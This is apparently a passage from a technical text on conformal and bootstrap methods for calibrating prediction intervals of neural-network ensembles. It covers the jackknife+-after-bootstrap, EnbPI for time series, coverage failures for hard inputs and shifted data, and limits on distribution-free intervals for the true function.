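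By the rank argument, recalibrating on few held-out examples can leave coverage noticeably below the target. The simulations used 30 held-out examples and a 90% target, so the procedure stops when the intervals cover 27 of the 30. Average coverage is then $27/31$, or 87%, and true coverage is below 90% for about 65% of held-out sets. To get 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the intervals must cover all 30 examples, or 96 if there are 100.

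Melev and Kauermann tested the method on linear regressions with 20 coefficients, not on networks. Their ensembles were Bayesian posteriors, some with priors centered far from the truth. Uncalibrated 90% intervals never reached their target coverage, and covered only about 50% under the worst priors. Calibrated intervals reached the target under moderate priors, but not under extreme ones or when the model lacked an important input. The researchers attribute the shortfall to numerical limits, because the outcomes lay so far out in the ensemble's tails that the required $q$ could be around $10^{-40}$.

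The quantiles of a bootstrapped ensemble's 100 predictions can't extend past the lowest and highest of them, so if the networks share a large bias, no choice of $q$ makes the interval wide enough. Intervals of the form $\hat f(x) \pm \hat q\,u(x)$ don't have this limit.

### Reusing the examples that each resample leaves out

Setting data aside for calibration leaves less for training. Contarino and colleagues compared 20 bootstrap and conformal algorithms for networks and found that cross-conformal prediction gave the best trade-off between interval quality and computation. This method divides the data into several parts and uses each in turn for calibration while training on the rest. A bootstrapped ensemble can avoid the extra training runs, because every resample already leaves out some examples that can be used for calibration.

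The jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) introduced in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, works as follows.

1. Train $B$ networks on resamples, as usual.
2. For each training example $i$, average only the networks that didn't train on it. Call this average $\hat f_{-i}$, and record the error $R_i = |y_i - \hat f_{-i}(x_i)|$.
3. At a new input $x$, compute $\hat f_{-i}(x) - R_i$ and $\hat f_{-i}(x) + R_i$ for every $i$.
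4. The upper end of the interval is the value in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ among the sums, sorted from smallest to largest. The lower end is the value in the same position among the differences, counted from the largest down.

This also avoids the double counting in Contarino's bootstrap formula, because each error comes from an averaged prediction and nothing is added to it.

The method's coverage is proven to be at least $1-2\alpha$, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed at least 80% coverage. This guarantee comes from the jackknife+, which retrains the model repeatedly, leaving out one example each time. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) proves the bound for any data distribution and any regression method.

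The factor of 2 comes from a counting argument. Suppose there are 19 training examples and one new one, and we compare the errors of each pair using the average of the networks that trained on neither example. The example with the larger error wins the comparison. If the 90% interval misses the new outcome, the new example has won at least 18 of its 19 comparisons. Suppose $k$ of the 20 examples won at least 18. Each of them lost at most once, so together they lost at most $k$ comparisons. But there were $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons among these $k$ examples, and each had a loser. So $k(k-1)/2 \le k$, which means $k$ is at most 3. The new example is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the interval misses with probability at most $3/20$. With more examples, this bound approaches $2\alpha$, or 20%.

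The matches are fair only if the procedure treats all 20 examples alike. Fixing $B$ in advance breaks this condition, because all $B$ resamples leave out the new example while fewer leave out any given training example. Kim and colleagues correct this imbalance by drawing $B$ at random from a binomial distribution. They expect the random draw to make little difference in practice when the ensemble is large.

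In their tests on three real datasets, 90% intervals covered close to 90% of new outcomes with ridge regression, random forests and small neural networks. They trained each model on only 40 examples because one comparison method needed a full ensemble for every training example. With 1,000 examples and ensembles of 20 networks, that method would take 20,000 training runs.

### Time series

Exchangeability fails for a time series, such as hourly output from a wind farm, because the order of the observations matters. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) adapts the jackknife+-after-bootstrap to this case. Its method, EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), resamples blocks of consecutive observations and computes left-out errors in the same way, but keeps their signs. To get the interval's endpoints, EnbPI adds two quantiles of the most recent $T$ errors to the ensemble's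 prediction, choosing the quantiles that make the interval as short as possible. As new outcomes arrive, it replaces the oldest errors with the new ones and does not retrain the networks.

Xu and Xie prove that coverage differs from the nominal level by at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16T)}{T}} + 4(L+1)\bigl(\delta^{2/3}+\delta\bigr)$$

when the noise is independent and has the same distribution throughout. Here $\delta$ limits the distance between the ensemble's predictions and $f$, and $L$ is the highest density of the noise. The bound holds at a given $x$ as well as on average, which split conformal prediction can't promise. In exchange, it assumes that the ensemble learns $f$. If the networks have a lasting bias, $\delta$ doesn't shrink and neither does the bound.

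The bound's constants are also very large. With 1,000 errors, the first term is 1.2, which places no restriction on a probability, and reducing it to 0.05 takes nearly a million errors. Xu and Xie describe the bound as a worst case. In their simulations, with 50 resampled models and a 95% target, coverage was close to 95% even for short series.

*Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) points to a weakness when errors depend on each other. In one of Xu and Xie's simulations, each error is 0.6 times the previous one plus fresh noise with standard deviation 1. A 95% interval based on past errors extends about 2.45 on either side of the prediction. After an error of 2.5, the next one averages 1.5, and the interval covers it only 83% of the time. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) adds that the networks become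 outdated if the series changes a lot, because EnbPI trains them only once. The benchmark *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes EnbPI's coverage as approximate and reached only in the limit of long series.

People often compare such methods on past data, discard those that clearly under-cover, and pick the one with the narrowest intervals from the rest. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, argue that a method can pass this check because there are too few data to reveal its under-coverage, and that methods that slightly under-cover tend to have narrow intervals. Near the target, the number of outcomes needed to detect a shortfall in coverage grows as one over the square of the shortfall. Telling 85% coverage from 90% takes roughly 150 independent outcomes, and telling 89% from 90% takes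 about 3,600.

### Hard inputs and changed conditions

The conformal guarantee is for coverage averaged over inputs. Suppose a network's errors are normal with standard deviation 1 at 90% of inputs and 3 at the other 10%. A constant-width interval with 90% coverage overall extends 1.93 either side of the prediction, and it covers 95% of outcomes at the easy inputs and 48% at the hard ones. Xu and Xie give the example of an interval for a patient's blood pressure that may be right on average over patients of all ages but wrong for that patient's age group. In Contarino's Boston tests, two methods that take their widths from left-out errors similarly under-covered the houses along the Charles River.

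If the analyst can identify the hard group in advance, calibrating it separately fixes its coverage, provided the group has enough calibration examples. A 95% interval needs at least 19 examples per group. Separate calibration can't be extended to every $x$, because most inputs never occur in the calibration set, and no method can guarantee useful coverage at each $x$ without further assumptions.

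The guarantee also no longer holds when new data stop resembling the calibration data. If the errors are normal and their size doubles, a 90% interval covers 59% of outcomes. EnbPI's moving window adjusts slowly. With a window of 1,000 errors, coverage is only 63% after 100 new outcomes and 81% after 500. Rescaling the spread has the same weakness. Palmer and colleagues found that their error bars failed for materials unlike those in the training data.

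### Why the same method can't cover $f(x)$

A calibrated prediction interval gives little information about $f(x)$. Suppose a network must predict whether a loan will default, and $f(x)$ is the probability that it does. If $f(x)$ is 1%, the answer "no" is correct 99% of the time, and if it is 5%, "no" is correct 95% of the time. The prediction set {no} has at least 95% coverage in both cases, so a lender can't use it to determine which probability is right.

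More data can't narrow a prediction interval below the width set by the noise in $y$. If that noise is normal with standard deviation 1, a 90% prediction interval extends at least 1.64 on either side of the prediction, even when the network is within 0.01 of $f(x)$. Held-out errors combine the noise with the network's own error, and separating the two requires knowing how large the noise is.

If no input repeats in the held-out data, a confidence interval for the true function $f(x)$ that is guaranteed to be valid without further assumptions must also be a prediction interval. The reason is that the data could come from either of two worlds. In the first, every visit to an input $x$ gives a new random outcome with average $f(x)$. In the second, one outcome for each input was drawn in advance from the same distribution, and every visit to $x$ gives that outcome. The data look exactly alike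 in both worlds unless an input occurs twice. The second world has no noise, so the true function at $x$ is the outcome $y$ itself. A 90% confidence interval that is valid in both worlds must therefore contain $y$ 90% of the time in the second and, since the data look the same, in the first too.

If outcomes are 0 or 1 with equal probability at every input, then $f(x) = 0.5$ everywhere. An interval that contains a fresh outcome 90% of the time must contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time, so its average length is at least 0.8. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a lower bound of this kind for all 0-or-1 outcomes whose inputs never repeat exactly. Since the bound doesn't depend on the sample size, no assumption-free method can take advantage of a simple $f$, even with a billion examples.

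Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition is enough. Let $M$ be the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the population, and let the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. (If they have no known limits, the interval must be infinitely long on average.) When $M$ is much larger than $n^2$, the interval can't shrink. When $M$ is much smaller, the shortest possible length is proportional to

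$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}.$$

The threshold is $n^2$ because a sample of $n$ examples contains about $n^2/(2M)$ pairs with the same input. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 equally likely inputs, that is about 50 pairs, although more than 90% of the inputs never occur in the sample. The product of the network's two errors in each pair estimates its squared distance from $f(x)$, because the noise cancels on average, as it did with Afrin and Shihab's two independent measurements.

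Lee and Barber turn these products into an interval around any trained network, with guaranteed average coverage of $f(x)$. The constants in their formula make it impractical. For 10,000 equally likely inputs, a million examples and a 90% level, the half-width exceeds 1 even if the network is perfect, so the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1. Averaging the roughly 100 outcomes at each input would do far better.

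For continuous inputs such as temperatures or pixel values, exact repeats hardly ever occur, so a short interval for $f(x)$ requires an assumption about how $f$ varies between inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also discuss intervals for the average of $f$ over a bin of similar inputs instead of for $f(x)$, where each bin contains many examples. For houses between 100 and 120 square meters, such an interval would aim to cover the average price in that group, which may differ from the average price at exactly 110 square meters.
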